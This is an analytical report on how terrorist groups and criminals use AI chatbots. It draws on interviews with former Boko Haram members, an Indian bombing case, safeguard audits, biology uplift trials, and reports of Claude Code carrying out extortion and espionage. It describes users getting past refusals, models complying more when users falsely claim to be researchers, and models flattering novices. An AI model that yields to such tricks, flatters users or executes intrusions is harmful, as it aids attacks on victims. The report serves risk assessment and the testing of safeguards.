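Researchers have less evidence of how organized groups use AI than of how lone attackers do, because investigators can often learn from a lone attacker's phone how he used a chatbot. Until 2026, most of the public evidence about groups came from material they had posted online. That material made AI look like a propaganda tool, because propaganda is the part of their work that groups want outsiders to see. In June 2025, for example, GNET described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging, "with little sophistication", and mentioned that the Islamic State's branch in Nigeria used it to edit videos and messages.

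In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said the group consulted chatbots before, during and after its attacks.

### Who Juelich interviewed, and about which years

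Nigeria's war with Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, JAS and ISWAP, which belongs to the Islamic State's network. Juelich interviewed former members of both in northeastern Nigeria, including former commanders. Although she had worked on the group for almost a decade, she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building.

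People who trust a researcher enough to talk about bomb-making are not a random sample. Their accounts can show how Boko Haram organized its use of AI, but not what share of its attacks involved AI.

The interviews probably took place in 2025 and 2026, though press reports disagree. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives those years, and The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, published in July 2026, places the interviews in the past year. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. However, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which includes an interview with Juelich, reports that the accounts cover AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one person could speak about 2025. Small Wars Journal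 seems to have mistaken the period the interviewees described for the dates of the interviews.

Former members could only describe what they saw before they left, so nearly all the evidence concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's. AI companies say their safeguards have also become stronger since then.

Juelich held about two interviews per person on average, so she could follow up on earlier answers. She could also compare two rival factions that had different trainers. Former members of both described specialist AI teams and lessons from outsiders. Their agreement is good evidence that the teams and lessons existed, but weaker evidence that the advice worked, because members of both factions could have overestimated what AI had done for them.

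### Teams, trainers and reviews

Each faction had dedicated AI teams, which had five to 20 members according to ASIS International. Their job was to question the chatbots, turn the answers into advice for commanders and train others. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions staffed the teams with trusted people such as bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers.

Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a team member, who put them to the chatbot and sent the answers back down. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders restricted access to keep oversight. The arrangement must have been slow at times, but it let people who could judge the answers see them first. A bomb-maker has a fair chance of noticing a chatbot's mistake before he acts on it, while an amateur may discover it only when his device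 fails or kills him.

Chan and colleagues suggest another reason for a group to have its trained members use AI. They think that in biology, users with some university training may gain more from it than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The same pattern is plausible for weapons. If it holds, people with intermediate skills gain the most from a chatbot, and an organization can choose them to use it.

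The Islamic State provided much of the training. Its operatives began teaching ISWAP to use AI in about 2023, both online and in person, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. HSToday describes one session that brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. The trainers answered questions afterwards. JAS learned from other jihadist contacts.

Juelich concludes, in a report quoted by ASIS International, that similar training has likely reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organization spreads technical skills across its branches. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because armed groups have long shared knowledge of weapons and drones through the same contacts.

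Groups therefore had an advantage even in using the chatbot. When a model refused a request or gave a poor answer, a trained user could ask someone more experienced for help, and former members said these users often got past the refusals. A lone actor has to work this out by himself, though he may find written advice. Juelich wants AI companies to test their safeguards against trained teams as well as individuals. Part of the groups' advantage may not last, because chatbots have become better at understanding badly worded questions, so there is less to teach than in 2023.

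A team with its own accounts, equipment and trainees can also keep working after it loses members, so losing people like the Islamic State's bomb engineers in Mosul would do less damage.

After attacks, the teams used AI to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI had helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes more sense.

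If the 20 die at the same rate as the 200 did, the group loses six men instead of 60. So the change could save many fighters even if AI didn't make each of them safer. It isn't clear how much a chatbot contributed to the lesson, since the advantages of small units are well known and 60 deaths would make most commanders reconsider their tactics. But Aum Shinrikyo's leaders carried on after their own tests had failed, so a regular review that commanders take seriously may be more useful than any one answer it produces.

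### What Boko Haram used AI for

The table sorts the reported uses by the four gaps. The last column is a judgement.

| Gap | Reported uses of AI | What the group had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing tactics, deciding how many fighters to send, reviewing attacks | Commanders willing to change their plans |
| Technical knowledge | Identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons, improving explosives and drones | People able to judge and apply the answers |
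| Acquisition | Some help with logistics | Money, vehicles, captured weapons, contacts abroad |
| Execution | Adjusting tactics during attacks, staying undetected | Fighters, practice and a tolerance for losses |

AI helped least with acquiring equipment. Boko Haram took some of its equipment from the Nigerian army, which a chatbot couldn't do for it. But captured equipment comes without training, so the group had a particular use for AI that could identify it and explain how it worked. A lone actor seldom has this problem because he usually buys a weapon he already knows how to use.

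One episode shows how advice and organization worked together. ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a military base but could not cross the trench around it. They had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and they asked a chatbot how to do the same. According to *the handler was the app*, dexteringram's blog post about the study, mechanics then tuned the motorcycles, and the riders practised on trenches they had dug until they could clear them. One former member told Juelich that the riders could make the jump in the next attack.

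The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were everyone who tried, about 70% died. These riders had the AI and still learned by trial and error, although another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The chatbot supplied technical knowledge, such as how a rider gets over a gap of a certain width, but this was only part of what the jump required. The idea came from a film, and the group already had the motorcycles. Mechanics used the chatbot's information to prepare the machines, and practice gave the surviving riders tacit knowledge that no written answer could. ISWAP lost 18 men and still had eight who could make the jump, whereas a lone actor with the same instructions and the same odds would probably have died before he reached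 the base.

Former members described only conventional uses. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, which Juelich treats as a warning about chemical and biological weapons. But a group like Boko Haram might hold back. Kempkey and colleagues argue that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and could lose all three by killing indiscriminately. CSIS worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no such supporters to lose. The groups best able to use AI's advice may therefore be less interested in mass-casualty weapons than some people who are much less able to use it.

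### Turning advice into capability

Chan and colleagues argue that groups are better than lone actors at turning information into operations, and Boko Haram is a real example of such a group. However, they offer no data of their own on this, and they are writing about biology, where the work requires a laboratory rather than a motorcycle workshop.

The same AI assistance can increase a group's chance of success more than a lone actor's if the group is better at carrying out plans. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of solving a technical problem from 30% to 60% for both, and success then depends only on execution. If the lone actor can carry out a sound plan 10% of the time and the group can do so 80% of the time, the lone actor's chance of success rises from 3% to 6%, and the group's rises from 24% to 48%. Both chances double, but the lone actor gains three percentage points while the group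 gains 24.

A group with its own bomb-makers would probably start well above 30%, so it would have less to learn from the chatbot. But with these figures, improving the group's technical knowledge by less than four points adds as much to its chance of success as a 30-point improvement adds to the lone actor's.

Groups also attack more often than lone actors. A lone actor usually makes one attempt, so if AI raises his chance of success by five percentage points, it adds 0.05 successful attacks on average. For a group that mounts 100 attacks a year, the same increase adds five successful attacks a year. The group has to learn how to use the AI's help only once and can then apply it in every attack. CSIS, which doubts that AI will transform terrorism, accepts that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks.

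The argument assumes that someone in the group can use the advice and that the group's leaders will let them. Boko Haram's AI teams also seem to have worked on problems close to what their members already did, such as repairing guns. A similar team working on a biological weapon could fail much as Aum did.

### Reasons to expect less

Boko Haram was killing large numbers of people long before it used chatbots. Its commanders had years of battle experience and could already learn from the internet and from foreign fighters. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA, that the new features were step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Those features help most when nobody nearby knows the answer, which is less often true in a large insurgency than for a teenager acting alone.

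HSToday reports that Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the report, which says that several improvements together enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The passage describes how help with recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communications could reinforce one another. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require knowing what the group could have done without each kind of help, which former members are badly placed to judge.

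Wells found no sign that AI had given the lone attackers of 2025 a capability they could not easily have got elsewhere, and the same might be true of most of the help Boko Haram's former members described. A group with contacts across the Islamic State's network could probably have found a human expert on most of these subjects eventually. But the chatbot could answer straight away, which matters more to people fighting a war than to someone with years to prepare.

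Leaders may also be slow to trust a new tool. According to CSIS, most terrorist groups are conservative organizations because a failed experiment wastes time and money and damages their reputation, and testing exposes them to surveillance. Few of their members are elite scientists or engineers who could get the most out of advanced technology.

Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that of the two main jihadist movements, al-Qaeda is more deliberate about AI and the Islamic State is quicker to try things. In June 2025 the Islamic State's Afghan branch declared AI literacy a religious duty for every Muslim. It then dropped the religious label, reportedly after other jihadists ridiculed it, but kept the practical guidance. Al-Qaeda's supporters have their own workshops and chatbot guides, but some posts on channels linked to the group argued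 that relying on AI for religious research was a sign of ignorance.

Boko Haram's leaders put people and money into AI but kept most fighters away from it, which suggests they trusted the tool more than their own men. Juelich acknowledges that Boko Haram is among the most adaptable armed groups, so other groups may well have done less with AI. But outsiders underestimated Boko Haram for a long time, which is a reason not to assume that a group isn't using AI just because nobody has seen it do so.

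The former members may exaggerate. Those who worked with AI have a reason to make that work sound important, and they may tell a researcher who studies AI what they think she hopes to hear. Honest people can also misremember. A bomb-maker who read a chatbot's answer, asked a colleague and then ran three tests may mainly remember the chatbot because it was new. But several people told Juelich about failures and deaths, which they would be less likely to mention if they were trying to make AI sound useful.

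Google disputed the findings. A spokesman told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could be right about what its chatbot, Gemini, told people. That wouldn't disprove what the former members said. Boko Haram had specialists ask the questions, and an answer too vague to help a beginner may be enough for a specialist who lacks one piece of information.

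### Do battlefield results support the accounts?

If AI made Boko Haram much more effective, some of the improvement should be visible in the war. Consistent with that, Byman and Margolis (2026), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, find that many formal terrorist groups are growing in strength, especially in Africa. ISWAP has also started to attack with drones. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* reports an attempted attack on a base in Borno, in northeastern Nigeria, with four drones carrying grenades, and calls it the group's first direct attack of this kind. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they had used AI to build better armed drones.

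None of this shows that AI is the cause. Armed groups in many countries have taken up drones, whether or not they used chatbots, and an insurgency can gain strength because it has more money or recruits, or because the army opposing it is weaker. The timing is weak evidence too, because ISWAP received its AI training in the same years that cheap drones were spreading.

Some of the claims are specific enough to check. Nigerian soldiers whose attackers jumped their trench on motorcycles would presumably remember it, and the army may have a record of the attack. According to the blog post about the episode, the fighters then took the base. If ISWAP switched from large assaults to small units, records of its attacks should show fewer fighters and fewer of its own deaths per attack after the training began. Air strikes could have caused the same change, because large columns are easier to hit,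 so a simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough.

Comparing the two factions would be a better test, because they had different trainers and may have started using AI at different times. Suppose ISWAP's losses per attack fell by a third in the year after its training, while those of JAS stayed level until its own training and then fell. Drones or air strikes would be an unlikely explanation for that pattern, because they would probably have affected both factions at about the same time. If both factions improved together, or neither did, the former members' claims about tactics would look weaker.

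Captured laptops and company records could add details that interviews can't, including the exact questions people asked the AI and the answers it gave. Rebecca Hersman, a national-security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have classified reports and researchers have interviews, but nobody can safely combine them. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would do so. She said of Juelich's interviews, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect," but thought they could become very valuable when combined with other evidence.

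For now, the interviews are much stronger evidence that Boko Haram organized itself to use AI than that AI made it more deadly. It is plausible that AI did make the group more deadly, and even a small improvement in such a violent group's abilities would be enough to do a lot of harm.

### The Red Fort explosion

On November 10, 2025, a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. It killed the driver, a doctor named Umer un Nabi, and 11 other people, according to The Week's *NIA chargesheet reveals Umar un Nabi revived dormant AGuH module* (2026). In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people, including Nabi. The charge sheet links them to Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, an offshoot of al-Qaeda's branch in South Asia.

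The network was larger than an autonomous cell and far smaller than Boko Haram. Singh (2026), in *Red Fort blast*, reports that the NIA traces it to a closed meeting in 2022, where members revived the banned group under a new name. Investigators allege that the network stockpiled guns and worked across several Indian states.

Investigators call Jasir Bilal Wani the group's "in-house engineer". According to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*, they allege that he used ChatGPT and YouTube to research how to make rockets and bombs, then built rockets and tested them in a forest with Nabi and others. CSIS describes the person who did this research as the principal accused, but the more detailed Indian reports identify that person as Wani and treat Nabi as the main attacker.

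The search that investigators quote was about a rocket, but the weapon that killed people was a car bomb. Investigators allege that the group developed the car bomb's explosive through its own experiments, and that Nabi set it off with a trigger of the kind Wani had helped to build. Wani's research may have contributed to that work too. But the reported allegations don't show that the bomb would have failed without ChatGPT's answers, or how much Wani learned from ChatGPT rather than YouTube.

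Wani allegedly also had a human teacher, Nabi, who did his own research on rockets and guided him. Nabi allegedly paid for parts, while another doctor supplied materials. In custody, Wani allegedly showed bomb-disposal experts how he made the rockets. That is good evidence that he could build them, but it doesn't show who or what taught him.

By the NIA's own account, Wani had money, materials, a mentor, helpers and somewhere to run tests. Someone alone with the same phone would have had none of these. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) reports that the NIA nevertheless calls the case an example of the "democratisation of terror technology", a phrase that suggests anyone with a phone could now do the same.

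No court has tested the allegations. A special court accepted the charge sheet in August 2026, and webindia123's *Delhi Red Fort blast case* (2026) reports that on November 5 the court was still scheduling arguments over which charges to bring. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) reports that the file includes 588 witness testimonies and more than 200 seized exhibits. A trial could show what Wani asked ChatGPT and when, though the prosecutors can probably prove their case without that evidence.

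The group's size also put it at risk of discovery. An engineer who can ask a chatbot needs fewer advisers, but this plot still allegedly involved at least ten people, any of whom could have led the police to the others. Investigators say the group hadn't set a date for the explosion and that Nabi panicked after police arrested several people in Srinagar.

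## Controlled tests: what chatbots answer and what people achieve with them

Researchers can't rerun a real attack without the chatbot to see what would have changed, but they can get closer to that comparison with two kinds of controlled test. In an audit, they send a chatbot harmful requests and check whether it answers. To measure uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's results, they need a trial, in which they give people a task, let only some of them use AI and compare the results.

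### Audits: does the chatbot answer?

In April 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 that all four chatbots produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques.

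GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, which is more than most audits do. It acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but thinks AI helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but measuring the time saved would require giving a second team the same assignment with only a search engine.

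Four successes in four tests show that a determined user can get a plan, but not how often such attempts succeed. If the true success rate were 50%, all four tests would still succeed one time in 16. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports results from a benchmark that covers many more models. Around a third of all responses from 27 models gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway.

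The result pools very different models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the benchmark published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that 23 of the 27 were open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the 27, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two don't explain the overall result, though. Leaving them out would lower the share from 33% to about 28%, assuming that every model received the same number of requests and that nearly all the answers from these two were usable.

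Counting models gives higher figures. On CBRN weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. In an October 2026 follow-up with more than 130 models, three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. A model could fail after refusing 299 of 300 requests and fully answering the other one. This standard is defensible because one answer may be all somebody needs, but a high failure rate doesn't mean that most requests succeed.

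The safeguards also varied with the topic and the user's stated purpose. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, which includes staying undetected. They complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, so the safeguards are less effective against attackers who lie about their purpose.

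Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, without following up, and calls its results a lower bound. An impatient lone user might also stop after one try, but members of Boko Haram's AI teams could take a refused question to someone more experienced. GAO's investigators, who persisted for hours, behaved more like those teams. Single-question tests therefore probably underestimate what a chatbot will tell an organized group more than what it will tell a lone actor.

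Some audits also check whether chatbots encourage violence. In one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, testers posed as 13-year-olds, and eight of ten chatbots helped them plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven instances.

### Why an answer is not yet uplift

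A chatbot's answer gives an attacker uplift only if it is correct, the attacker understands it and acts on it, and he couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism tested the last condition by having software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. It then graded the difference between the search results and the chatbot's answers. The test did not have anyone try to use the answers.

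The same chatbot answers can help one user much more than another, and an audit of those answers would not show the difference. Suppose a project depends on ten answers and the chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time. A beginner who can't recognize a mistake has a 35% chance of ending up with ten correct answers, while a specialist who spots and corrects half the mistakes has a 60% chance.

*Guardrails Under Test* argues that a long conversation can help someone in many small ways, such as correcting a misunderstanding or overcoming a hesitation, while people who dismiss uplift tend to imagine one decisive disclosure. This is a fair point, but a test that asks each question once can't confirm it, because the claim is about how people change over weeks of conversation.

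### The trials of 2024

RAND, an American research organization, had teams of three plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots from 2023. Expert judges found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating biological threats. People with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate than people with only the internet, but Chan and colleagues describe the gain as mild at most and not significant.

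In OpenAI's study, experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale, while students gained 0.25. The difference could be due to chance, though it fits the idea that people with training get more out of a chatbot. RAND's study is unusual because it tested teams, but it had only about a dozen, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The teams also had no laboratory, money or materials.

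Both studies show that the chatbots of 2023 gave little help to people planning on paper, but this is almost no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they tried to teach themselves techniques that researchers use to produce viruses, working on harmless stand-ins.

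Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the others had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere between a quarter of the rate without it and 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

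At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI users than of the other participants reached the step. In growing cells, 69% of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

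Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to choose sample sizes that can detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold gain as an example. Given the range of the pooled estimate, a fivefold gain is very unlikely for these novices with these models, but a doubling is still possible. For organized groups, the smallest worrying effect could be much lower, because a group that already succeeds 30% of the time cannot improve fivefold.

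The models' mistakes were part of the problem. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. They also didn't always use the models well, since 40% never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

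Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who have never tried laboratory work with a chatbot may therefore overestimate how much it would help.

The trial gave participants much of what a real attacker would have to obtain, including an equipped laboratory and a list of available materials. They worked on separate tasks instead of one complete project, and they couldn't message anyone or ask for help online. In effect, Hong and colleagues tested lone beginners who had a group's laboratory but no help from other people.

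### Biology on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gain with models of roughly the same generation. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one task, either with or without AI.

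Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is about 3.5 times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times (range 2.63 to 6.87) is larger, apparently because it is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers compared with wrong ones. The improvement is big by either measure, but novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong.

Their scores were low partly because the problems were hard. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28% and novices without it scored 5%, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

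AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the task where AI would have helped most. The result is uncertain because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If they are right about the paper, people who already have the right source gain less from a chatbot. This would apply both to a group with a specialist and to a lone actor with a good textbook.

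The models alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices were also overconfident. When people with AI said they were completely sure, they scored only about 45%.

The two trials' results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that AI helps people answer questions. Hong and colleagues tested whether people could use such answers to produce cells, DNA and viruses, which also takes equipment, patience and steady hands. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of the two effects because the tasks were so different.

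### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Critics think laboratory trials understate the risk, partly because models have improved since. Participants in the 153-person trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and the last new model arrived in their final week. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. Better models would probably help most with the DNA task, where wrong answers were a major obstacle.

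The critics also argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume. One such analysis, described by Chan and colleagues, reports that current models can accurately guide someone through producing a live, dangerous virus. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, suggests that people call knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered pieces of information in their heads without years of experience to connect them, but a language model can. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on his team's test of laboratory troubleshooting.

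If Götting is right, much of what looks like skill is information that nobody has bothered to write down, and a chatbot can supply it. The 153-person trial partly supports him. In it, 55% of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard for novices because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Kenney's doubts about learning practical skills from manuals seem to apply less to videos.

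Over 90% of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks, but nobody knows how many failed for lack of manual skill. Some had the wrong DNA sequence, which is a gap in technical knowledge, and others may have run out of time. The trial therefore doesn't show that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped most novices, so the critics have less to refute than they suppose.

Accurate instructions are not evidence that a beginner can follow them. To settle whether beginners can, researchers could repeat the trial with current models and record why each person failed. Tacit knowledge would look like a weak barrier if better models raised the success rate from 5% to 40%, and a strong one if novices made fewer mistakes on paper but still failed in the lab.

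Machines might also take over some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Someone with such a robot needs less hands-on practice, but needs the money to buy it and the knowledge to check its work. This way of getting around the tacit-knowledge barrier therefore favours organizations and wealthy individuals.

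Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Transformer reports that in exercises run by Google and Anthropic, models generally made experts faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

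However, a lone attacker can be an expert, such as a resentful virologist, and many armed groups have no scientist. Trials that compare experts with novices measure one advantage that groups often have, but not others, such as being able to divide the work and pay for another attempt.

### What the tests leave out

The table sorts the results by the four gaps.

| Gap | Audits | Trials | Still missing |
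|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | All four chatbots in GAO's test produced feasible plans | No significant gain in 2024; better plans from biologists with doctorates in 2026 | Whether people with better plans achieve more |
| Technical knowledge | About a third of answers gave usable help | Large gains on computer-based biology | Evidence from subjects other than biology |
| Acquisition | Some advice on getting materials | The laboratory trial supplied everything | Whether AI helps people obtain things |
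| Execution | Advice on avoiding detection | Modest progress on laboratory steps | Delivery, staying undetected and months of practice |

The evidence is strongest for technical knowledge, which is easiest to test in an office. Trials provide hardly any evidence on acquiring materials. This is a serious omission, because purchases exposed the Cologne ricin plotter and failure to obtain material stopped al-Qaeda's nuclear project.

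The trials also concentrate on biology, while most attackers use guns, vehicles or bombs. This focus is reasonable because an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than a bomb, and no ethics board would let volunteers practise bomb-making. But a result about growing cells may not apply to an attacker who needs to fix a drone.

Among the published trials, RAND's small teams come closest to an organized group. No trial gave a team money, equipment and months to practise, the advantages that are supposed to let groups turn advice into operations. AI companies sometimes see real attempts. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Their failure doesn't show whether they got further than they would have without AI.

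Trials on groups are lacking partly because they need so many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25%, researchers need about 50 people with AI and 50 without. For a rise from 30% to 40%, they need about 360 in each condition. If the trial tests teams of five instead of individuals, that becomes more than 3,500 people in total.

### A fair comparison of lone actors and groups

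Researchers could compare lone actors and groups on a harmless task, such as building a solar-powered water pump of their own design from parts they have to find themselves, then keeping it running outdoors for a month. The task requires planning, technical knowledge, buying within a budget and practical work, and judges can easily tell whether the pump works.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people or groups without AI, AI alone, and the two together. To compare lone actors with groups, researchers would need both individuals and teams, each with and without AI. Everyone should have web search, and the teams should have time beforehand to assign roles and practise together. The comparison with AI alone would show whether people added anything to the model's answers, at least for the parts of the task that a computer can do.

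A team of five may also succeed more often than one person just because it has more people, which can make organization look more useful than it is. If individuals succeed 10% of the time, at least one of five people working separately will succeed 41% of the time, so a team with a 41% success rate has gained nothing from working together. Researchers should compare each team with five people who work separately and have the same total budget, then check whether AI widens or narrows the difference, both in relative terms and in percentage points.

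Besides whether each team succeeded, researchers could record how far it got, how long it took, how many attempts it made, and who noticed the chatbot's mistakes. The step-by-step results from the 153 novices suggest that this detail would make smaller trials useful. A harmless task can't reproduce the pressure of hiding from the police, but researchers could count how many purchases and outside conversations each project required. If AI reduced these for individuals but not for teams, it would help lone actors stay hidden even if their pumps worked no better.

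Someone who does well on a safe stand-in task, such as building a pump, may not do well on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. They also suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, because large trials take months and new models appear much faster. Those estimates would need regular checks against laboratory results, since the models that did so well on written biology tests in 2025 gave novices only modest help with lab work.

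## Cyberattacks, where AI can also carry out the attack

In the laboratory trials, novices had to turn a chatbot's answers into physical work, and they lost much of the benefit in doing so. Hackers don't have that problem, because they break into computer networks by sending commands, which an AI agent can also send. AI can therefore carry out part of a cyberattack as well as explain it.

Acquisition is also cheap. Many hacking tools are free, and criminals sell each other stolen passwords. Murray and colleagues give the amateurs in their risk models a budget of up to $1,000 per operation. A crew of ten professionals gets about $1 million, a tenth of what Aum Shinrikyo spent on biological weapons that never worked. Computer crime therefore gives a rough idea of what happens when AI can help with all four gaps. If organized groups still have an advantage over lone hackers, it must come from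 something other than materials, equipment or manual skill.

### The first published cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort victims. The campaign affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and mostly demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

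Claude both gave advice and carried out steps of the attacks itself. It looked for ways into the victims' networks, moved through them, sorted the stolen data, and used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. That is plausible if impact means the number of victims, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. The criminal gave Claude a detailed guide to their preferred methods, which suggests they already knew a good deal about hacking. AI may therefore have helped more by saving labour than by supplying skills the criminal lacked.

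The same report describes an organization that used AI to make up for its workers' lack of skill. North Korean operatives got remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences to earn money for the government's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers extensively, so AI may let it use people it would once have had to train or reject.

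Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

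If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, a lone hacker could do the work of five to ten people, and a team of ten could do the work of 50 to 100, provided the team has enough worthwhile targets.

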